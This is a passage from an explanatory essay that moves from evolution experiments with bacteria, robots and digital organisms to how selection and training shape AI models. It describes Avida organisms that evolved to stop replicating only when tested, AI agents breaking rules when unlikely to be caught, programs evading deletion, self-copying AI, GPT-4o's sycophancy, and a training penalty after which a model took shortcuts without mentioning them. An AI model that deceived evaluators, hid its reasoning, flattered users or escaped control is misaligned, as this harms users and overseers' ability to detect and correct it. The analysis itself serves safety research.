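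At every setting, chance affects which genes get copied, an effect called genetic drift. Suppose half of 1,600 genomes carry a certain gene, and the next 1,600 are random copies of them. The gene's share will typically rise or fall by about 1.25 percentage points. A gene that leaves 5% more copies than its alternative also changes by about 1.25 points per generation at first, but selection always pushes its share up. Over 25 generations, the random changes partly cancel, typically leaving a net change of about 6 points, while selection adds about 27.

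When r equals c/b, selection favours neither sharing nor keeping, so it doesn't oppose the random steps. Hamilton's rule can then predict that populations will scatter, but not where any one of them will end up.

### The same rules, different strategies

Replicates can also differ when the behaviour has a large effect on fitness. Elfwing and Doya ran ten populations of mating robots at each of seven food levels, and the amount of food didn't predict whether a population would become foragers, trackers that waited for partners to turn around, or a mixture.

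The unmixed populations are puzzling, because in the mixed population that Elfwing and Doya tested, robots of either type left more offspring than the others when their type was rare enough. Trackers should therefore have spread in the forager populations, and foragers in the tracker populations. But the test used robots from only one population, and foragers and trackers in other populations may have fared differently. In some populations, the necessary mutations may also never have arisen, or may have died out by chance.

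The mixed population wasn't settled either. Some of its trackers almost always waited for a partner, while others waited only when they had plenty of energy and a battery was close. Foragers were a third type, and the three types had two stable mixtures. Selection between these mixtures was so weak that the population moved from near one to near the other within its last 20 generations. The average number of offspring barely changed (19.1 and 19.3), so final fitness was much easier to predict than the strategies behind it.

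In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller found when such a split happened. They evolved 20 populations for 1,000 generations, each with 100 groups of 20 cloned robots. Robots scored points for time spent on a food source, which they could detect only when they were on it. They could also shine a blue or a green light. In every population, the robots evolved to shine one colour while on the food, about 86% of the time on average. In nine populations, they also evolved to shine the other colour when away from the food, to signal that there was none there.

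| | One signal | Two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 11 | 9 |
| Average score within their own population | 0.196 | 0.168 |
| Average score in competition with other populations | 0.111 | 0.140 |

The populations diverged within about ten generations. In the one-signal group, the food signal soon became more common than the signal away from food, which then disappeared. In the two-signal group, the signal away from food spread first, and the robots came to rely on it. When Wischmann and colleagues blocked that signal, these robots' scores fell in every generation after the first. A mutation that changed either the signal or the response to it would have lowered their scores in a similar way, which probably explains why no two-signal population switched to the more efficient system.

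The robots had evolved without meeting members of other populations. When Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, the one-signal populations lost 43.6% of their score and the two-signal populations lost only 16.1%, which reversed their ranking. Someone who had picked the population that performed best in the original setting would probably have picked a worse one for the new setting.

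Even 20 replicates give only a rough estimate of how often each outcome occurs. Finding 11 one-signal populations out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 32% to 77%. All three maze populations evolved to drive with their six-sensor side in front, but three runs are even weaker evidence. If robots evolved to drive the other way in 60% of runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of not seeing it in any of three runs. Robots driving the other way ran into corners, and knowing this cause gives us a better reason to expect the same result again than the three runs do.

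### Whether finite populations reach the stable mix

In the Hawk-Dove game, the predicted stable share of hawks is V/C, but this calculation assumes an infinitely large population. Elfwing and Doya describe a dispute about whether the prediction holds in finite populations. Fogel and colleagues simulated such populations and found that the results at best differed significantly from the prediction and at worst looked nothing like it. They questioned whether evolutionarily stable strategies could explain behaviour in real, finite populations. Ficici and Pollack replied that the two methods Fogel and colleagues had used to select parents could account for the difference.

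A selection method can have this effect even in a very large population. In the earlier example, with a prize of V = 2 and an injury cost of C = 5, the stable share of hawks is 40%. When hawks make up 45% of the population, they score 0.425 on average and doves score 0.55. If agents leave copies in proportion to their payoff plus a baseline of 10, the hawk share falls to 44.7% in the next generation and continues towards 40%. Suppose instead that the payoffs are the same but a program keeps only the best-scoring half, and that each agent scores exactly the average for its type. Doves make up 55% of the population and all of them outscore the hawks, so they fill the surviving half and the hawks disappear in one generation.

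Ficici and Pollack's reply matters for robot experiments because many of them copy only the top scorers. In the maze experiment, for example, the experimenters discarded the lower-scoring genomes. With this kind of selection, it would be hard to predict from the payoffs alone how many hawks would remain.

Population size still has some effect. Elfwing and Doya estimated from fitness measurements that the stable share of foragers was about 25%, but the population they measured had only 10 foragers among its 80 robots (12.5%) in the last generation. Selection was weak between those two shares, so a population this small could easily drift between them.

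### Replaying evolution in bacteria

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from an earlier point, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. He thought the experiment was impossible, but biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 such studies. Replicates usually changed in similar directions, but they differed more often in the traits and genes behind fitness than in overall fitness.

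The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. They live in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 had evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness. Mutations often affected the same genes in several populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

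Travisano and colleagues (1995) used these bacteria to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* defines chance as random differences in which mutations occur and succeed, and history as differences in the genes that populations start with. Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and fed them maltose instead of glucose for 1,000 generations. They attributed differences between the three populations from the same clone to chance, any further differences between clones to history, and changes shared by all 36 populations to adaptation.

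Bacteria that had all adapted to glucose differed greatly in how well they first grew on maltose, even though maltose is just two glucose molecules joined together, according to The LTEE, the experiment's website. Selection then made the populations alike mainly in the traits it acted on. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness had become similar, whatever their history, while cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, remained more dependent on history and chance.

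The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one of the 12 original populations has evolved the ability to use it, after more than 31,000 generations, and that population then grew several times larger. Blount and colleagues describe how researchers replayed this population's evolution thousands of times from samples frozen at 16 points in its history. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely.

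*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain the long wait. The ability would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but rare mutants that had it couldn't compete with others that were rapidly improving on glucose. Those improvements then made the ability harmful for a time. It became slightly useful again after further mutations, and by then competition had slowed enough for the new mutants to survive.

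Biologists still argue about how much this case proves. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population in the experiment has evolved the ability in another 20 years. But Blount and colleagues cite researchers who obtained more citrate-using mutants through long and intense selection for them. So an outcome that is very rare under one kind of selection may be fairly easy to get under another.

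Early success can be misleading too. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage was less fit than its rival at first but eventually replaced it. Replays from early samples showed that this was more than luck, because the lineage was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. In five flasks of *E. coli* left for years without new food, the same genes mutated repeatedly in different populations. But according to *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, more than a third of these genes showed signs that their mutations depended on the population's earlier history.

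### Replays with digital organisms

With digital organisms, researchers can replay evolution faster and record every mutation. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used Avida, the software used in the experiment on displays and choosy females, to study how organisms evolve to learn associations. They took genomes from successive points in a lineage, started many populations from each one, and counted how many evolved learning. A single mutation that looked unimportant when it occurred could make learning much more likely to evolve later.

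*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier Avida experiment with a difficult task, checking whether two numbers are equal. Organisms evolved the ability in about half of the replicates, by different routes and with 17 to 43 instructions. On some routes fitness fell before the ability evolved, and in two cases the steps leading to it included a mutation that halved fitness.

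In another case from their collection, organisms in the simulator Aevol could act altruistically by secreting a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. The researchers kept this reduction small until secretion evolved, then increased it. Most populations soon stopped secreting. Some continued, and they did so again when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

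The explanation was in their genomes, where the genes for secretion overlapped with genes for metabolism. A mutation that stopped an organism from helping its neighbours would usually have damaged its metabolism as well. Somebody could have predicted which populations would continue to help from their genomes, but not from the costs and benefits, which were the same for every population.

Fighting programs can instead converge across runs. In the game Core War, small programs try to disable each other inside a shared computer memory. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write and improve these programs over many rounds, starting each run from a single program. It reports that the programs became effective against a wider range of opponents and that independent runs became more alike in behaviour. Combat may favour one general-purpose approach, but the language model's biases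 could also have pushed the runs in the same direction. Because the programs could only fight, the results give no evidence about whether cooperation would also have converged.

### Digital organisms that stopped replicating during tests

The best-known story in the collection by Lehman and colleagues comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without letting them also evolve to replicate faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

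Replication rates stayed constant at first, but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, whereas the inputs in their normal environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, but they replicated quickly once they were back in the population.

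Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms replicated faster when they performed certain tasks, and they now evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, it could benefit from the tasks for the rest of its life. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

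Like the discs in the camouflage game, these organisms passed a test that they couldn't understand. Deleting fast replicators favoured any mutant that replicated quickly in the population but slowly in the test, and the fixed inputs made this possible.

Other stories in the collection concern behaviour that depended on an accident of the original setting. In one case, the experimenters always alternated food and poison, so neural networks that simply ate every other item seemed to have learned which foods were poisonous. An evolved electronic circuit could tell two signals apart, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. Both scored well in the conditions they evolved in, and from those scores no one could tell that they would fail elsewhere.

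### Why the stories can't give a rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32. The stories prove that surprising results happen, and experimenters who read them will know some good places to look for trouble. But the stories can't be used to estimate how often such results happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. The rate would be about 3% if the 32 stories came from 1,000 experiments, but 0.03% if they came from 100,000. Researchers were also more likely to remember and send in an entertaining failure than a dull success.

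Researchers probably encounter surprises more often than published papers suggest. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the bug, run the experiment again and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often surprises occur, but the answers would depend on what people remember and consider surprising. Checking every replicate of many experiments for the same kinds of failure, including replicates with good scores, would give a better estimate.

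### Predicting conduct towards people

If people's reactions strongly affect which agents get copied, the direction of change should be fairly predictable, as it was when breeders selected foxes for tameness. The mechanism that evolves is much less predictable. One run might produce agents that help people generally, and another might produce agents that help only under test conditions, even though both could have the same test results.

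If people's reactions don't affect which agents are copied, selection doesn't act directly on how agents treat people. Some behaviour is still more likely than others. For example, robots with the same sensors and the same maze will probably all steer around a person's foot. But where selection among the agents allows several ways of treating people, replicates may differ in which one they evolve, much as the bacteria differed in cell size. A population whose members have evolved to be peaceful with each other could then be harmless to people in one run and dangerous in another.

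The way agents treat people could also persist for reasons unrelated to people. If the behaviour shared genes or connections with something the agents needed, as secretion did in Aevol, it might survive even when it reduced their fitness. Researchers would have to examine the controllers to find out whether this had preserved kindness or aggression.

Testing more replicates reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If researchers evolved 20 populations, introduced a person to each, and saw no harm in any of them, the result would, by the usual 5% standard, be compatible with harmful behaviour in up to about 14% of replicates. It would also apply only to the kind of encounter they had tested.

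## AI models in use: bred by humans or selected blindly

Companies that sell AI models release new versions several times a year, build on the successful ones and withdraw the rest. Unlike most robots and digital organisms in evolution experiments, these models deal with people constantly, and people's reactions affect which models continue. The companies control the copying, much as the Novosibirsk breeders did with their foxes, but they also compete with one another in a market which no one directs. Researchers disagree about whether this is breeder selection or already close to blind selection, in which variants spread through their own success without anyone choosing them.

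### Why competition might favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI models meet all three. Companies offer different models, make new ones by modifying old ones or reusing their data and methods, and win more customers with some than with others.

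Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a model leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if models with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its copies, and E(wΔz) is the average of the product wΔz.

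Suppose two models are equally common, but one flatters users in 20% of its replies and the other in 60%. If the second is copied three times as often, the average rate of flattery rises from 40% to 50%. If developers also retrain every copy to flatter 20 percentage points less often, the average falls to 30% instead. The equation holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether selection or the developers will have more influence.

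Hendrycks expects selection to outweigh developers' efforts to shape AI agents, because competition will weaken those efforts. He predicts that companies will hand more decisions to AI agents and drop the checks that slow them down, since a company that keeps the checks will lose business to one that doesn't. The agents will also differ in how strictly they follow rules. An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the second should do better whenever it can break the law unnoticed. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build considerate agents, others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

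That advantage depends on enforcement. If an agent gains 1 unit by breaking a rule unnoticed and loses 20 if caught, it comes out ahead on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Stricter rules handicap an agent where enforcement is weak but could help it where enforcement is strong.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends to. An AI system that takes over somebody's job often counts, and so would the power loom. The word therefore covers much more than aggression, and evidence that AI is replacing workers wouldn't show that it is becoming hostile to them.

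### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They point out that dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many gentle, obedient dogs because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

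Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while AI models are fully domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways that weaken the comparison. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a useful feature can spread from one lineage to another. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch and partly predict the result, whereas a mutation is random.

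Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI systems are safe. An army that bred AI systems for lethality would have complete control over their reproduction. People have bred some dogs to fight, and the Siberian rats bred to attack people's hands are an even clearer example. Control over reproduction lets breeders decide what kind of behaviour evolves, so the result depends on what they want and how well they test for it.

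Boudry and Friederich think competition between companies need not lead them to neglect safety, and give aviation as an example. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because an airline with a poor safety record loses customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They give nuclear power as a similar example.

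They also give two reasons AI is harder to regulate. It has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. A further difference is that an airline's customers are on the plane and share the risk, while someone who buys an AI system to write advertisements or screen job applicants may not notice or mind the harm it does, because it falls on other people.

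A clever system might also work out what its developers are testing for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, since the system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide it. But earlier experiments count against this reply, because Ofria's digital organisms had no motives and still evolved to stop replicating only when they were being tested.

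Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that selfishness could build up by selection only if it increased over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and selecting against it. Breeders who notice a problem can correct it in the next generation, and AI developers can correct it faster by retraining. The dispute therefore depends on how well developers can detect selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

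### Breeders, ecosystems and escape from control

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. They argue that cheating and deception evolve reliably in ecosystem scenarios, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone choosing which programs survived.

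This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction. The disagreement is about whether people can remain breeders. Farmers have selected animals for their coats or milk, which don't affect a farmer's ability to keep an animal in a field, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect how well people can control it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry and Müller's team is partly based, says that breeding has made animals easier to control over thousands of years, while selection for intelligence will make AI more likely to deceive people and escape.

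Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a drive to dominate doesn't come automatically with greater ability, and that somebody has to program it in or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. Boudry's example is chess computers, which people have improved for decades. They now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control than before.

Boudry's chess example doesn't fully support the argument. A chess program can only choose moves, so playing better gives it no new way to affect its operators. An AI agent that can write software and use the internet may get better at bypassing security as it gets better at its work. Boudry is right that ability doesn't create an inclination to escape. But if people rely on a system being unable to escape, greater ability removes that protection, whatever the system is inclined to do.

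Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that imperfect control favours whatever can get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 10,000 self-copying programs can evade a deletion tool, and the tool removes 99.9% of the others. After one sweep, about ten ordinary programs remain for each evader, so evaders make up about 9% of the survivors. If the survivors multiply at equal rates and the tool sweeps again, evaders make up about 99%. Evaders can spread this way only if the survivors can multiply, which is why Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI to be complete.

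Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably get loose eventually, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have adapted to each other for decades without disaster, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. These precedents are somewhat reassuring, though neither involves an opponent that can reason about its situation. Boudry acknowledges an exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI on our side.

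### Many breeders with different aims

Anyone can copy and modify an AI model once a company has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that this process looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

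Boudry replies that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and dog owners have bred for such different traits that no single type took over. If a platform selects an AI system for addictiveness, the harm comes from people who want profit, as it does with cigarettes.

That identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't make the outcome easier to predict or prevent. Each buyer or hobbyist may choose deliberately, but nobody chooses the overall result. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between breeding and blind selection, in which people change a breed over time simply by favouring certain animals. Much of what happens to AI models after release probably fits that description.

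For this reason, the two sides interpret the same systems differently. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system selects a program from an archive, rewrites it, tests the new version on coding problems and keeps it if it is useful or interesting enough. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the coding problems, and that none of the programs can reproduce outside the experiment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest agreeing on measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become able enough to evolve that it needs special controls. Without them, regulators would have to decide case by case whether humans are still directing a system's selection.

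### Rare failures that breeders miss

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry together with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even fully controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can test complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Such tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures.

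If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 500 million people then each have one conversation with the model in a week, it will do the dangerous thing about 5,000 times.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders were in the same position. For thousands of years they selected animals by how they looked and behaved, with no knowledge of genetics or embryology, and domestication worked anyway. But every puppy is slightly different, so a rare flaw that a breeder overlooks may affect only one dog, whereas all copies of an AI model share the same flaw and can be in use around the world before anyone finds it.

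Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that self-copying would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Boudry doubts that language models deceive people in the relevant sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring when the trick works, so its genes benefit. Boudry argues that a deployed chatbot gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. The model is only continuing a kind of text in which deception makes sense.

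This is probably true of many single conversations, but too strong as a general claim. If users prefer a model that pleasantly misleads them, their ratings and subscriptions affect how the next version behaves. The same can happen within training. When El and Zou rewarded small models for winning over an audience, the models made more false claims in most cases.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry less about practical measures than about theory. They invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Boudry criticises the principle for ignoring the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the most important measure on either view.

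### Submissive models and satisfied buyers

If people select which AI models succeed, Heylighen (2026) expects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the models will become submissive and sycophantic, meaning that they tell people what they want to hear. Living things evolved to stay alive and compete for resources, whereas AI models succeed by producing answers that satisfy somebody else, so Heylighen sees no reason for them to develop a desire for power. The danger is that a sycophantic chatbot may agree with a person who has delusions or suicidal thoughts.

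The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion by comparing buyers with mates in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026). When customers like a model, its maker earns more and produces more of the same, so the model "reproduces". This favours usefulness, and also sycophancy. Military buyers, by contrast, value obedience to an extreme degree, in Cowen's view, and some want systems that kill. The main risk from military AI would then come from the people giving the orders.

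Cowen also uses the comparison to explain why consumer AI should be fairly safe. A woman may have children with an unfaithful man who treats her badly, and her sons may inherit his habits and have many children themselves. Her preference for such men can then spread even though it made her own life worse. Cowen sees no similar process among buyers of AI.

Fisher's runaway process needs offspring that inherit both a trait and the preference for it. Subscribing to a flattering chatbot produces no such offspring, so B in Lande's equations is zero, and the preference doesn't change by this route however strongly buyers favour flattery.

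Preferences can still change by learning. Someone who gets used to constant agreement might start to find honest criticism rude and give it lower ratings, which would help make the next model more agreeable. That would be a feedback loop somewhat like Fisher's, with habits and ratings in place of genes. It could run much faster than genetic change, but people could reverse it by changing their minds, or a company could interrupt it by no longer using the ratings.

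A preference can also harm the person who has it without being heritable. Cigarettes sold well for decades, although smokers' preferences were not inherited together with the tobacco's traits. Buyers reject a harmful product only if they notice the harm and can bring themselves to give the product up, and people may be slow to notice that flattery harms them.

The comparison also fails when one person chooses a model and another is affected by it. An employer may pick the system that answers customers' complaints, and an army picks one to use against its enemies. Partner choice, as with the cleaner fish, is a better comparison for an ordinary user who can switch to another model, but it protects only those who choose the model.

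### Why training is selection only in a loose sense

Training shapes much of a chatbot's behaviour before any customer chooses it. In one common method, reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, people or programs rate them, and the training software adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. Heylighen, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, calls this "selection by consequences", in which successful responses survive and the others disappear.

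In a simple case, training a model on ratings follows the same arithmetic as evolution. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a frank one 80% of the time. Raters score the flattering answer 1.2 and the frank one 1.0, and training changes the probabilities in proportion to the scores. After one round, the probability of the flattering answer is 0.2 × 1.2/(0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.0), or about 23%. After ten rounds, it is about 61%. A gene with a 20% advantage would spread at the same rate.

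But an answer isn't an organism. It has no offspring, and no population of models is competing. The software keeps a single model and adjusts its weights by calculating a gradient, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the expected score. In symbols,

new weights = old weights + η × gradient

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A mutation is equally likely to occur whether it helps or not, and selection sorts out the results afterwards. With a gradient, the change is already aimed at a higher score.

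A model also uses the same weights for all its answers, so training that makes one flattering answer more likely may make the model more agreeable on different subjects. Such correlated traits make it hard to predict the full effect of a reward from the rewarded behaviour alone.

Selection in the stricter sense happens after training, when a company compares candidate models and releases one, or when customers move to a competitor. There have been few rounds of it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before May 2025, while Boudry thinks blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for dominance. If a current model behaves badly, its training is usually a more plausible explanation than evolution among models.

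This weakens Hendrycks's argument as an account of today's models, but it doesn't make them safe. Gradient training can produce flattery or concealment faster than evolution could. It can do so whenever such behaviour raises the training score, even if the models don't compete or have an interest in surviving.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen at a company that was trying to prevent it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

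The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

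OpenAI had also tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This is a strong example for Heylighen and Cowen, since pleasing users was part of the score and the model became too eager to please. However, OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

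The case also supports both sides of the dispute about breeding. OpenAI controlled the model's reproduction throughout and reversed the change within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder. But it had bred for sycophancy, which its own guidelines discourage, and its tests of outward behaviour had missed the trait even though it was common. The sycophancy was easy to correct because millions of people saw it at once. A fault that users liked and outsiders couldn't see might have lasted much longer.

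### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision, and users protested again.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts written from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. The table shows the main reasons, and a post could count towards two.

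| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's manner and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

The campaigners therefore had mixed motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a smaller study of 1,482 posts, found signs of attachment such as companionship in 27% of them, while other users complained that a tool they had built their work around had disappeared without warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. Wu's figures don't fit this well, since many posts complained about replacements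 or about how OpenAI had made the decision. But people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that AI agents would be harder to switch off if they became part of people's personal lives. This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o, which the protests helped to keep in ChatGPT for about six more months. The record contains no evidence that the model was trying to achieve this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* includes one researcher's warning that the attachment itself is a safety concern, because a model that responds well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. If companies regularly kept the models that people were most attached to, selection would favour attachment, whether or not it was good for the users.

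A single case can't show that they do. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests, and by then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models*. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because GPT-4o was no longer the default. But it also shows that a company may disappoint only a small share of its users by retiring a model.

OpenAI says that feedback from users who missed GPT-4o's warmth shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Unlike a fox breeder, the company could pass on one trait without the rest of the model, so behaviour that people like can outlast the model that had it, as GPT-4o's manner did.

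OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months before the first protest, so the campaigners were defending other versions of GPT-4o. Their campaign therefore doesn't show that thousands of people wanted sycophancy. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the second protest partly to the newer model's colder personality. People can want warmth without flattery, though the two may be hard to separate in practice. The posts also came only from people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they don't show how many users were glad to see the model go.

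### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also punish behaviour they don't want. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that in one training run, Google mistakenly subjected this written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open cases would have made the penalty look successful.

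Lo and Zhao's model predicts that harsh penalties favour AI systems that fake good behaviour, because the fakers outcompete honest rivals. Google's model, however, had no rivals or offspring. Training presumably just made it less likely to write the words that brought a penalty, and it could do that more easily by not discussing a shortcut than by giving up every shortcut. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

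Boudry claims that deception puts AI models at a disadvantage because developers retrain them whenever they find it, but retraining works only against the deception that developers find. If they train against the visible signs of misconduct, as Google did by mistake, they may lose the evidence they need to find the rest.

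## Experiments that could measure evolved behaviour toward humans

To measure evolved behaviour toward humans, researchers would need agents that inherit their behaviour, a person or a stand-in whom the agents can help or harm, and enough repeated runs to compare. Researchers have proposed a few such experiments, and one economist has run an experiment that comes close.

### Robots bred as companions

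*Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (Godin-Dubois, Weissl and colleagues, 2024) proposes evolving something like artificial pets, robots or virtual agents with enough abilities to sustain themselves. The researchers think people will come to trust such creatures only through repeated interactions that benefit both sides.

The plan has four nested loops. A program evolves the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures, which can also learn. It periodically picks creatures that do their task well, can sustain themselves and learn quickly, and a prospective user narrows the selection. The user's choices either guide further evolution or lead to a physical robot with 3D-printed parts. A person then spends time with the robot and judges it on criteria such as autonomy and helpfulness. These judgments feed back into the evolution, or the robot goes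 into use. Godin-Dubois and colleagues compare the process to a much faster form of domestication.

This plan would measure helpfulness toward people directly, but the people rating the robots would also decide which ones reproduce. Any trait that earned good ratings would spread, including an appealing look. A second group whose ratings had no effect on reproduction could check for this. The plan also has no comparison group that evolves without human choice. So far it has produced a prototype robot but no results.

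### Closed simulations

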